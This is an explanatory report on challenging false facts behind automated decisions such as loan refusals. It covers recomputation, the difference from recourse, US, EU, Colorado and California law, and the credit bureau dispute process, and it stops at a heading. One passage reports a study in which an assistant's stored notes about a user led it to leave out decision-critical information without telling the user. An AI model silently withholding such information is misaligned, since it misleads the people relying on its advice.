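# Contesting the inputs to an AI decision and recomputing the outcome

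## What does it mean to contest an input and recompute a decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person from recorded facts, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an insurer pays for a treatment. An input is any fact about the person that the system used, whether the person typed it in or the system fetched it from a record, inferred it from other data or kept it from an earlier conversation. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) write in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that the large datasets behind such decisions "almost always contain errors". Input contestation is a challenge to a past decision on the ground that it relied on a false input. Its goal is usually recomputation, which means running the same decision procedure again with the corrected input.

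### A decision as a function of recorded facts

Take an invented lender. Every applicant starts with a score of 720 and loses 40 points for each late payment on file. Approval needs a score of at least 660. For an applicant with n recorded late payments:

score = 720 − 40n; approve if score ≥ 660

Two recorded late payments give 640, and the lender refuses.

Engineers call each measured fact that goes into such a calculation a feature. This lender uses one feature and a formula that a person wrote. Many systems instead use a trained model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A computer has tuned these numbers to fit past cases, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid.

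Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe the general form of such a decision in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so the lender estimates the probability from the applicant's features. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let x be the true values of those features, x′ the values on file, m the model and t the threshold. The lender would prefer to use x but has only x′, so it approves the application if m(x′) > t.

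The applicant supplies some of the values in x′, such as her age and the amount she wants to borrow. Others come from her transaction history in the bank's databases, and the bank may also collect public records and court judgments. Freiesleben and colleagues list possible errors in these values, such as an outdated employment status, redundant entries in her credit history, or court records that concern a different person with the same name. She typically knows only the values she entered herself.

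### Wrong fact, wrong model, wrong rule

A refusal can be mistaken because x′, m or the rule around them is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss cases of each kind in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, but they classify them differently.

The simplest case is a wrong fact. Suppose Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system turns her down because the debt-to-income ratio it has on file is too high. That ratio is wrong, either because it is out of date or because a clerk mistyped a figure.

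Huang and Grote illustrate a wrong model with an imagined hospital whose software predicts chronic fatigue. It rates Yaojun as high risk because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he also has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and low iron does not hold for him. Correcting his file would not help, because the entry about his diet is already accurate.

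Kyle Behm's case is a real example of a wrong rule. Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after personality tests. The objection in the discrimination suit over his case was that the test results were irrelevant to the work, an objection that would stand even if every score were accurate. An applicant to the invented lender could similarly argue that the 660 cutoff is too strict, or that a late payment during a hospital stay should not count.

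An article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit points out that it is often unclear which of these complaints a person may bring. From here on, this report considers only the complaint that a fact is wrong. Its great advantage is that the challenger can accept the lender's model and threshold in full. If the lender accepts the corrected fact but still defends the old result, it has to doubt its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues formalize this point as a theorem.

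The border is not perfectly sharp. Huang and Grote also mention that the bank in Aisha's case might compute the ratio with an incorrect formula. The ratio would still be a false figure about her that the approval step used, so she could contest it as an input. But the bank would need to correct its formula rather than her underlying records, and other applicants' ratios would presumably be wrong too.

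Recomputing a decision can account for only some kinds of missing information. If a file shows no credit history for someone who has repaid several loans, the recorded value is false, and the corrected value can go straight into the calculation. But if software accuses a student of cheating and she brings her professor handwritten drafts, a rerun can't take them into account because the software has no input for drafts. A person has to weigh them.

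### Contestation is not recourse

Most of the technical work on unfavourable automated decisions concerns recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), an early paper, defines it as a person's ability to get the result they want from a fixed model. The later literature also takes the model as given. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), for example, looks for the changes that require the least effort from the person. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a rejected loan applicant has recourse when she is told why the lender rejected her and how she could obtain the loan in future. This definition does not address whether the lender should have rejected her.

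Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse "narrowly conceived" from appeal, which is close to what input contestation means here. Suppose one person has defaulted on several loans and is ineligible until her finances improve, while another repaid on time and in full but has a default on file. The first needs recourse and the second needs an appeal. Both might receive the same list of changes that would reverse the decision, but the first would read it as things to do and the second as entries to fix. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore propose a notice under which people who believe their profile should already reflect these changes can appeal to the relevant authority, and others can make the changes by a given date.

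Suppose the invented lender tells an applicant with two recorded late payments, "With one fewer late payment, we would have approved you." This is a counterfactual, a statement of what the outcome would have been if some input had been different. It is useless as recourse, because she can't go back and pay last year's bill on time. But if one of the late payments is someone else's, the statement gives her most of what she needs to contest the decision.

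Huang and Grote call recourse forward-looking because it aims to change a future decision, and contestation backward-looking because it aims to change a past one. They add that the parties' interests also differ. Recourse assumes that the two sides cooperate and that the applicant accepts the decision as sound. Contestation starts from the suspicion of a mistake, which the institution may have reason to hide because exposing it could lead to lost trust or liability. A lender can give advice without admitting a mistake, so advice is probably easier to get than a review. But an applicant who gets only advice may spend a year making up for missed payments that were actually someone else's.

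In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. They found no consensus on what contestability is, beyond agreement that it should protect individuals. Their own concept is broader than appeal and includes the channels and review processes through which people bring a challenge. Contesting an input is much narrower and excludes complaints about discrimination or about whether to automate at all.

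### Five steps, any of which can fail

For a challenge to succeed, the applicant has to learn which facts the lender used, find the wrong one, prove it is wrong, have it corrected and have the decision run again, and any of these steps can fail even after the earlier ones succeed.

People can't learn the facts behind a decision unless they know it was made. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on US states that used algorithms in government decisions. In some cases the state didn't notify people of a decision, and in others it gave inadequate explanations or too little information about how to appeal.

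Showing people their records is easy and should catch most of the obvious errors. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask Aisha to confirm that her record is correct and up to date, which they say "guarantees that any error will be identified". That seems too strong. Freiesleben and colleagues note that people overlook mistakes even in values they typed in themselves. Some values also have no obvious true counterpart to check against. For example, a self-employed person whose expenses vary from month to month may be unable to tell whether an estimate of her monthly spending is wrong.

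The person contesting an input must then prove that it is wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. An applicant who paid on time can produce a bank statement, which might do both. If the late payment belongs to a stranger's account, she has to show that the account was never hers. People do not keep documents about accounts they never had, so she may get a review but lack the evidence to overturn the decision.

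Correcting an input often depends on someone other than the decision maker. A lender may buy its information from a credit bureau, a company that compiles files on consumers and sells reports from them, and the bureau gets that information from banks and debt collectors. Correcting one copy can leave the others unchanged.

Even when every copy is right, the refusal stands until somebody runs the decision again. Inviting the applicant to reapply is a weaker remedy than rerunning the original decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes classes to reach a university's grade cutoff and finds a year later that the cutoff has risen. They raise this as a problem for recourse, but it affects late corrections just as much. If the lender has since changed m or t, a new application won't show what the applicant asked to know, which was what the lender would have decided at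 the time on the true facts.

Some challenges fail for reasons unrelated to the facts. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Users often found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never got a response. Other people cannot contest a decision themselves. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a hospital patient on a morphine drip whose insurer has labelled a treatment "non-routine", and argue that family and friends must be able to contest the label on the patient's behalf.

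### What a rerun can change

At the invented lender, recomputation takes one subtraction, so it is easy to see when a correction matters.

| Error on file | Score on file | Corrected score | Decision after the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments, one a stranger's | 640 | 680 | Approved |
| Three late payments, one false | 600 | 640 | Still refused |
| Three late payments, two false | 600 | 680 | Approved |
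| Two late payments, both true; street misspelt | 640 | 640 | Still refused |

The refusal turns into an approval exactly when the file shows two or more late payments and the applicant actually had one or none. The applicant whose score rises from 600 to 640 has completed all five steps and still has no loan. That result is right by the lender's own standard, because the lender would also have refused her on the true facts. The correction may still help her with another lender, such as one that requires only 620.

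For the applicant with two false entries, removing either one alone gives 640 and another refusal. If she tests them one at a time, she will conclude that neither mattered, although together they caused the original refusal.

The misspelt street is a real error, but this lender's formula does not use the address. A different system might use addresses to match people to files, and there a misspelling could have attached the stranger's late payment to the applicant's record.

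### Why language models make the first two steps harder

This assumes a known list of inputs. The invented lender's list has one item, but a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, may have no such list.

The model works from its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens, or fragments of text, supplied to the model when it generates output. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's letters and bank statements into the context and asks for a recommendation, any sentence in them may be an input, and there are no column headings to show which ones count.

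Facts can also arrive by routes that the applicant never sees. One is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a request is made and places them in the model's context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named the technique, contrasts these outside documents with parametric memory, meaning facts a model can reproduce from its trained weights without a document in its context. People can directly inspect and revise the documents, but not the facts stored in the weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, rates outside stores strongest in supporting provenance, the record of where a fact came from and which steps it passed through before it reached the decision. It rates parametric memory weakest for auditing and deletion.

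An assistant's saved notes about a user can also become inputs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by holding the scenario, the question and the saved facts fixed and changing only the assistant's picture of the user. Stored preferences made later answers leave out decision-critical information without notice. In some conditions, the model had written the notes itself after an unrelated conversation. The experiment tested advice to users, so it does not measure the effect on decisions like loan approvals, but it does show that a remembered remark can act as an input to an unrelated question.

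An agent's inputs change as it works. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent may start with little more than file names and web links and load the contents when it needs them. It writes notes to itself and rereads them later. When the context is nearly full, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. It can also hand part of the job to a second agent, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

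Suppose a lender's AI agent searches for an applicant's name, opens a court record about someone else with the same name, writes "history of missed payments" in its notes and discards the record. Only the note reaches the final step. No list of inputs exists for the applicant to check before the run, and one exists afterwards only if the lender kept a log. Even with the log, she would have to work out from "history of missed payments" that the agent had read another person's court record.

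Asking the model which facts it relied on is a poor substitute for the log. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) notes that language models' explanations are often unfaithful to their decision process, and gives this as a reason users cannot effectively audit their own agents. A complete log at least limits the search to what the system gave the model, though it will not show anything the model supplied from its weights.

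## Does the law give a right to a new decision, or only to a corrected record?

US lending law gives applicants a right only to a corrected record. A refused applicant can make a credit bureau fix its file, but the lender does not have to reconsider her application. EU law goes further with a right to contest some automated decisions, though it does not define what the decision maker must then do. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 comes closest to an explicit right to both a corrected record and a new decision.

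### Learning which facts the decision used

The main US statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It covers credit bureaus, the furnishers that supply them with facts, and the lenders, employers and insurers that use their reports.

Job applicants get the best protection, because they see the evidence before the decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, an employer who plans to reject someone partly because of a bureau's report must first give her a copy and a written description of her rights. Haynes (1998) explained in a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff letter, *Section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, that she can then discuss an error with the employer before it acts. If the employer takes the correction into account, no decision needs to be recomputed. But the statute sets no minimum wait between the copy and the rejection. For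 some trucking jobs with remote applications, the employer may reject first and notify the applicant within three business days.

Bureaus have a separate duty when they sell employers damaging public records, such as convictions or lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* requires a bureau to tell the applicant at the time, unless it keeps strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date.

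In lending, the notice comes after the refusal. A lender that refuses credit wholly or partly because of a credit bureau's report must tell the applicant, name the bureau, and disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to get a free copy of her file and can dispute its contents. The U.S. Code also requires a notice when a lender approves an applicant on materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its customers get.

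The lender does not have to give her the report it read, though a 2011 FTC staff commentary notes that the Act does not prohibit it from doing so. If the lender declines, she would have to request her file from the bureau. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* entitles her to the information in that file "at the time of the request", its sources, and the names of companies that recently obtained reports on her. If a furnisher has updated an account since the refusal, her copy will differ from what the lender saw.

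Her rights are much weaker when the facts don't come from a bureau. If a lender refuses a personal loan because of information from another third party, she can write within 60 days and learn "the nature of the information". This rule would probably cover the earlier example of a lender's AI agent that opens a stranger's court record. She might learn that the lender used court records, but not necessarily which record, and the rule gives her no procedure for disputing that record.

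A separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, the reasons must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The agency added that such notices help people correct creditors' mistakes. In May 2025, it withdrew an earlier circular on refusals by complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but the statute and its regulation still require lenders to give reasons.

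Even an honestly stated reason may not identify the false fact. An applicant given the reason "late payments on other accounts" knows where to look, but she still has to go through her file to find the account that isn't hers. The list of factors behind her score has the same problem, and it normally includes only four factors.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives broader access. Under Article 15, a person can ask any organisation that holds data about her for a copy, including data it inferred or collected itself. She can also ask where the data came from and who received it. If the organisation made a solely automated decision with serious effects, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

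The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after a credit agency's automated assessment. The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be adequate, stating the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If an agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

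Freiesleben and colleagues argue for a stronger form of this, "what-if access", which is a right to submit a limited number of altered inputs and see what the system would have decided. They think the GDPR's right to an explanation may already include it, but the Court's ruling grants less, since it lets the agency choose which variations to describe. They concede that what-if access could expose proprietary information, but argue that the right to contest risks becoming meaningless without it. Their argument seems right for a person with one false fact on file, because she needs only a single query with the corrected value, which would reveal very little about the model.

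In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Under such a rule, a lender might argue that an applicant gathering evidence to contest a loan refusal is abusing the right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to a correction or a new decision. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring or hiring, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final choice.

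Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the Act's main rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but Article 86 is in another chapter. A lender could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until the classification rules apply.

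### Proving that a fact is wrong

The law puts part of the burden of proof on the credit bureau. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau must investigate a dispute free of charge and delete or modify any item that proves inaccurate or incomplete or that it cannot verify. In principle, an applicant with a stranger's late payment on her file can win the dispute without proving that the account was never hers, though much depends on what the bureau accepts as verification.

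The U.S. Code also requires a business that dealt with an identity thief to give the victim free copies of the application and transaction records within 30 days, although the business may first ask for a police report and a sworn statement. But the statute defines a victim as someone whose details another person used or transferred for identity theft or a similar crime. The definition excludes an applicant whose file a bureau has merely mixed up with that of someone with the same name, even though she needs the same records.

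The statute lets veterans settle one kind of dispute with a single document, which few other disputes allow. If the Department of Veterans Affairs has taken over a veteran's medical debt, the veteran can send the bureau the department's notice, and the bureau must delete the debt from the veteran's file.

The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for accuracy and requires it to be able to show that it complies. A person who disputes a fact can also use Article 18 to restrict the organisation's use of the data while it checks. In California, under regulations implementing the state's privacy law, a person's assertion may be enough to establish that information is inaccurate if the business did not originate it and has no documents to support it. That would help the applicant with the stranger's account, but California's law largely exempts data that the FCRA covers.

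### Correcting the record and its copies

When a bureau deletes or modifies a disputed item, it must tell the furnisher and send the consumer a revised report. It must tell the lender that refused her only if she asks.

Under section 611(d) of the FCRA, when a bureau deletes an item from a consumer's file, she can ask it to notify earlier recipients of her report, and it must do so. She can name anyone who received the report for employment purposes in the past two years, or for any other purpose in the past six months. Her file disclosure, however, lists lenders that obtained a report in the past year, so she may learn that a lender received the false item nine months ago and be unable to make the bureau notify it.

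The wording also covers only deletions and notations that the consumer disputes an item, not modifications. If the bureau changes a debt from $5,000 to $500, the text does not clearly entitle her to have the bureau tell the lender.

The bureau also can't simply send the lender a new report. FTC staff explained that earlier recipients may no longer have a lawful purpose for receiving one, for example because they rejected the consumer's application. This rule protects people's privacy, but it means the lender that most needs the corrected report can't get it without a new reason, such as a new application.

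The GDPR does more to correct copies of the data held by others. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. Under Article 19, the organisation must then pass the correction on to every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty applies even if the person does not request it, and it has no six-month limit. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients are.

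### Can a score or a prediction be inaccurate?

All these rights to correction assume that the disputed item can be true or false. A record of a late payment clearly can be, but this is less clear for a credit score or an inference such as "likely to leave within a year".

US law mostly does not address this question for credit scores. A consumer's right to see her file does not cover scores and other risk predictors, although she can request a credit score separately for a fee. If a bureau distributes a score that another company developed, the U.S. Code does not require the bureau to process a dispute about that score, only to tell her how to contact the developer. She can still dispute the underlying items in her file, and a later score will use the corrected file.

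European scholars disagree about whether an inference can be inaccurate. In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue that it can. They define an opinion as the product of known facts about someone and a framework for interpreting them, and use "inference" as a synonym, so credit scores and doctors' diagnoses both count. They attribute the opposing view to the legal scholar Tobias Herbst, among others. On that view, an opinion cannot be inaccurate because it depends on its framework rather than on an objective reality against which it could be checked.

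Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that some frameworks are clearly more reliable than others. People trust a trained doctor's diagnosis over a layperson's, and a doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using an unsound method. Negligence law already makes such distinctions, so data protection law could include a similar test of whether an inference is accurate enough for its purpose. They also respond to the objection that companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad inferences. They say this may be true in some industries, but a superfluous duty does no harm there and other people still need it.

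They also point out that an inference can easily be mistaken for a fact. In Khelili v. Switzerland, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, police found business cards on a woman, inferred that she was a prostitute and put this in official records. If such a record omits where the label came from, another agency will read the label as established fact. The same danger arises when an AI agent writes "history of missed payments" in a note.

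Both sides can draw on the Court of Justice's ruling in Nowak (2017), which concerned a failed accountancy exam. The Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate's wrong answers are accurate data about what he knew. The answers would be inaccurate if the examiners had attached another candidate's script to his name. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's actual evaluation. The example of the comments favours the narrower view, because it concerns a misreported judgement rather than a bad one.

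Judging accuracy by purpose also means that data with small errors can still count as accurate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a sequenced genome with a few wrong data points per million, which is accurate enough to identify someone. By the same reasoning, the misspelt street in the invented lender's file would be accurate enough for its loan decisions.

The narrower view already supports many challenges to an input. A person can show that a score used someone else's late payment, or that the number on file is not the one the model produced. She can't refute a prediction just by pointing to the outcome. If a model gives her a 30 percent chance of default and she then repays, the estimate may still have been sound. To contest the prediction itself, she would have to challenge the method, as Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would allow, and that is closer to a complaint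 about a wrong model than about a wrong fact.

In US hiring, people still dispute whether the FCRA's rights apply to AI scores at all. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers. They argue that its output is a consumer report because the company compiles information about applicants and rates their likely success from zero to five. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or employers provide. The CFPB advised in 2024 that the Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that advice in May 2025.

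If the plaintiffs are right, an employer who relies on such a score must show the applicant the report before rejecting her, and she can dispute the facts in it with Eightfold. If they are wrong, she may never learn that a score existed. The plaintiffs do not seek to establish a general right to have the employer decide again.

### Who has to decide again?

The FCRA does not require anyone to redo the decision. The bureau must correct the file, but the lender made the decision, and it owes a refused applicant only notices and disclosures. The refusal notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The U.S. Code does not specify what a lender must do when a bureau notifies it of a deletion, so the lender may do nothing with the notice. It may also reconsider voluntarily, and it has a commercial reason to if the applicant now looks like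 a good customer.

The GDPR comes closer to a right to a new decision. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards.

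Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation. The right would mean little if an organisation could ignore the challenge, so the most natural reading is that someone must reconsider the case. But the text does not set a deadline or a standard of proof, and it does not require the organisation to rerun the same model with the corrected fact. A human reviewer could accept the correction and still refuse for another reason.

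In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the limit to "solely automated" decisions could have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

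An applicant can therefore take her challenge to the company that holds the model and the data. This is an improvement over US law, where a bureau can refer her to the score's developer. But a new score does not by itself give her a new loan decision, and the ruling did not order banks to reopen refusals when a score changes.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have provided both remedies. After an adverse decision in which a high-risk AI system was a substantial factor, a company would have had to disclose its principal reasons and the type and sources of the data. It would also have had to let the person correct false personal data and appeal the decision, with human review of the appeal where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

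The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the explanation owed after an adverse decision and the right to correct factually wrong personal data, and adds human review and reconsideration as far as this is commercially reasonable. That limit could excuse a company from a long manual review, but it seems less likely to excuse a lender from rerunning software with one corrected number.

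California gives businesses more choice over which remedy to offer. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as lending or hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can ask how it worked in their case and can generally opt out of it. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

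As of December 2026, Colorado's law is not yet in force, and many California businesses still have a month to comply. The table compares these laws on the five steps of a successful challenge.

| Step | US credit (FCRA and reasons rule) | EU (GDPR and AI Act) | Colorado, from 2027 | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which facts counted | Notice of refusal, reasons and score | Access to the data and the logic | Explanation after an adverse decision | Access to the logic and outcome |
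| Find the wrong one | Free copy of the bureau's file | Copy of all personal data | Same explanation | Access to personal data, with exemptions |
| Prove it wrong | Bureau deletes what it cannot verify | Organisation is responsible for accuracy | No detailed standard | Person's word may be enough |
| Have it corrected | Bureau corrects; lender hears on request | Organisation corrects and tells recipients | Right to correct | Right to correct, with exemptions for credit data |
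| Get a new decision | No right | Right to contest some automated decisions | Human reconsideration, if commercially reasonable | Human appeal, if offered instead of an opt-out |

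## How does a credit report dispute work?

A consumer who finds a wrong entry in her credit file can dispute it with the credit bureau, which must investigate. In most cases, the bureau reduces her complaint to a short code and sends it to the furnisher that supplied the entry. The furnisher judges whether its own entry is correct and replies with another code, and the bureau keeps, changes or deletes the entry accordingly.

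The CFPB described this process in detail in two cases it brought in January 2025. Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, agreed to pay a $15 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). Experian, which typically handles over a million a month, is fighting the CFPB's lawsuit. The claims about Experian below are allegations from the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025).

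### From the filing to the furnisher's answer

Suppose a borrower owes a bank $5,000, and the bank agrees to settle the debt for $3,000. She pays the $3,000, but the bank never updates her account, and her credit file still shows $2,000 overdue.

She can file a dispute by mail, by phone or online and attach evidence such as the settlement agreement. In *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, the CFPB advises people to contact the furnisher as well as the bureau. Furnishers must investigate disputes that consumers send them directly, but consumers can't sue to enforce that duty, so writing only to the bank would be risky.

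The bureau first considers whether it can resolve the dispute itself. At Experian, an employee decides whether the consumer's documents are conclusive enough to justify the requested change. Experian calls this an internal update and resolves only a minority of disputes this way. Equifax has a similar process for a few kinds of document, and it sends disputes about bankruptcy records to a contractor that searches public records.

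For most other disputes, the bureau fills in an Automated Credit Dispute Verification (ACDV), a one-page electronic form that identifies the consumer and shows the disputed account as it currently appears in her file. The form gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code, sometimes with a line or so of free text, and the bureau can attach her documents. The bureau sends the form to the furnisher over e-OSCAR, a web platform that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus. The ACDV is typically their only communication about the dispute.

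The furnisher must investigate and review all the relevant information the bureau sent. Banks that contributed to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006) said they compared the form with their own records, which Wells Fargo said could include payment history, collection notes and loan documents. A furnisher that finds an error must also send the correction to every other nationwide bureau it gave the information to.

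The furnisher then returns the form with a two-digit response code indicating that the entry is accurate or that the bureau should change or delete it. If the entry needs changing, the furnisher adds the new data. The furnisher can't use the form to explain how it investigated or why it reached its answer.

A furnisher may delete information without accepting the consumer's claim. In December 2023, e-OSCAR added response code 13 for information that was accurate when last submitted but that the furnisher has deleted under its own policy. Similarly, a furnisher may change an entry only to update a balance.

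The FCRA sets a deadline for each stage:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Bureau notifies the furnisher | Five business days after it receives the dispute |
| Furnisher answers and bureau completes its investigation | 30 days after the bureau receives the dispute |
| Bureau sends the consumer written results | Five business days after it completes the investigation |

The bureau gets 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information while the dispute is pending. If the furnisher doesn't answer in time, the bureau must treat the entry as unverifiable and delete it.

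Furnishers usually answer well before the deadline. According to the bureaus' trade association, furnishers answered 54 percent of the disputes sent through e-OSCAR in April 2004 within a week and failed to answer only 6 percent within 30 days. Even consumer groups that criticised the system told the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board that speed was generally not a problem. But the CFPB alleges that one bureau, Experian, missed the five-day deadline for notifying furnishers in more than 2 million disputes from early 2018 to October 2021.

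### How the reason for a dispute gets lost

The borrower with the settled debt goes to Experian's website to choose a reason for her dispute. The CFPB alleges that the menu has no option for a settled account and that the site tells people in her position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then converts her choice into code 106, "Disputes present/previous Account Status, History". Code 010, "Settlement or partial payments accepted", would describe her dispute much better. Experian's employees use code 010 for disputes by phone or mail, but the company allegedly does not allow it for online ones.

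The bank therefore learns from code 106 only that she disputes the status or history of her account. An employee who looks up the account will find $2,000 overdue and may confirm the entry. With code 010, the employee would have known to look for a settlement. With code 106, the bank will learn of the settlement only if the free text or an attached document mentions it.

The website also allegedly has no option for disputing the date a consumer first fell behind. That date starts the seven-year period after which most negative information must come off a credit report, so a wrong date could keep an old debt on a consumer's file for years too long.

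Disputes by phone and mail have coding problems too. The CFPB alleges that Experian's employees use the code for "Claims account closed" when a consumer says she has paid, even if the file already shows the account as closed. It also alleges that they use a code meant for disputes with no specific reason when the consumer did give one. At Equifax, the CFPB found that the online choices matched fewer than a quarter of the company's internal codes. Equifax's procedures encouraged employees to pick from a small set of common, generic codes, and the free text was sometimes "cryptic or garbled".

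In 2006, e-OSCAR offered 26 dispute codes. The bureaus' trade association refused to let the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board publish the list because it feared that credit repair companies, which file disputes for paying clients, would misuse it. Some furnishers reported that 30 to 40 percent of disputes arrived with catch-all codes such as "other", and the bureaus added free text to only 30 percent of disputes. Yet most furnishers said they usually received enough information to investigate. The catch-all codes may have slowed furnishers down more often than they led to a wrong answer, though furnishers are not neutral judges of their own accuracy.

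A vague code can also protect a furnisher in court. In Westra v. Credit Control of Pinellas (2005), the bureau did not tell the furnisher that the consumer was a victim of identity theft. The furnisher checked the name, address and date of birth on the account and confirmed that it was his. A federal appeals court held that this was a reasonable investigation, given what the bureau had told the furnisher. But a thief who opens an account in someone else's name usually supplies the victim's details, so this check tends to confirm the false account.

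Courts have expected a more thorough investigation when the furnisher knew what the dispute was about. In Johnson v. MBNA (2004), a card issuer knew that a consumer denied being jointly responsible for an account. It checked only its computer records, not documents such as the original application. An appeals court upheld a jury's verdict that this investigation was unreasonable.

### What happens to the consumer's evidence

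The FCRA requires the bureau to review all relevant information from the consumer and to pass it on to the furnisher. In 2006, bureaus generally did not forward documents. Their trade association argued that most disputes came without useful documents, and that forwarding a consumer's letter raised privacy concerns because it might discuss several creditors' accounts.

The ACDV can now carry images of documents, though not always reliably. In October 2023, e-OSCAR announced a fix for a fault that prevented a furnisher's employees from viewing an image after a colleague had opened it.

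Documents can also fail to reach the furnisher. The CFPB alleges that Experian's employees sometimes fail to attach relevant documents, although company policy requires them to. The missing documents might include decisive evidence, such as a letter from the furnisher's own debt collector acknowledging full payment.

The CFPB found that Equifax employees did not review most of the documents consumers submitted online, which violated the company's own policy. Equifax also rejected credible documents for formal reasons. It generally required a document to show the consumer's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell consumers when or why it had found a document insufficient. For example, it might have rejected a bank statement that proved a consumer's claim because the statement showed only part of the account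 number, and never told the consumer why.

### When the furnisher's answer makes no sense

Some answers from furnishers cannot be true. According to the CFPB, Experian has accepted answers in which a consumer's overdue balance was larger than the total she owed, or in which a borrower first fell behind on a loan a month after paying it off. Experian allegedly used preset rules to alter some of these answers so that they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher which figure was right.

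A bureau could catch such errors without knowing anything about the underlying loan. It could also compare a furnisher's answer with the consumer's documents or with the rest of her file, which may already record a bankruptcy or a settlement payment. The CFPB alleges that Experian routinely does neither. The CFPB found that Equifax in the vast majority of disputes accepted the furnisher's answer without any review, and that its automated rules missed some illogical answers.

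Bankruptcy disputes would be especially easy to check, because federal court records are available online at low cost. But Equifax's procedures did not call for employees to check those records, even when a consumer's documents contradicted the answer from Equifax's contractor.

### Unclear results and deleted debts that return

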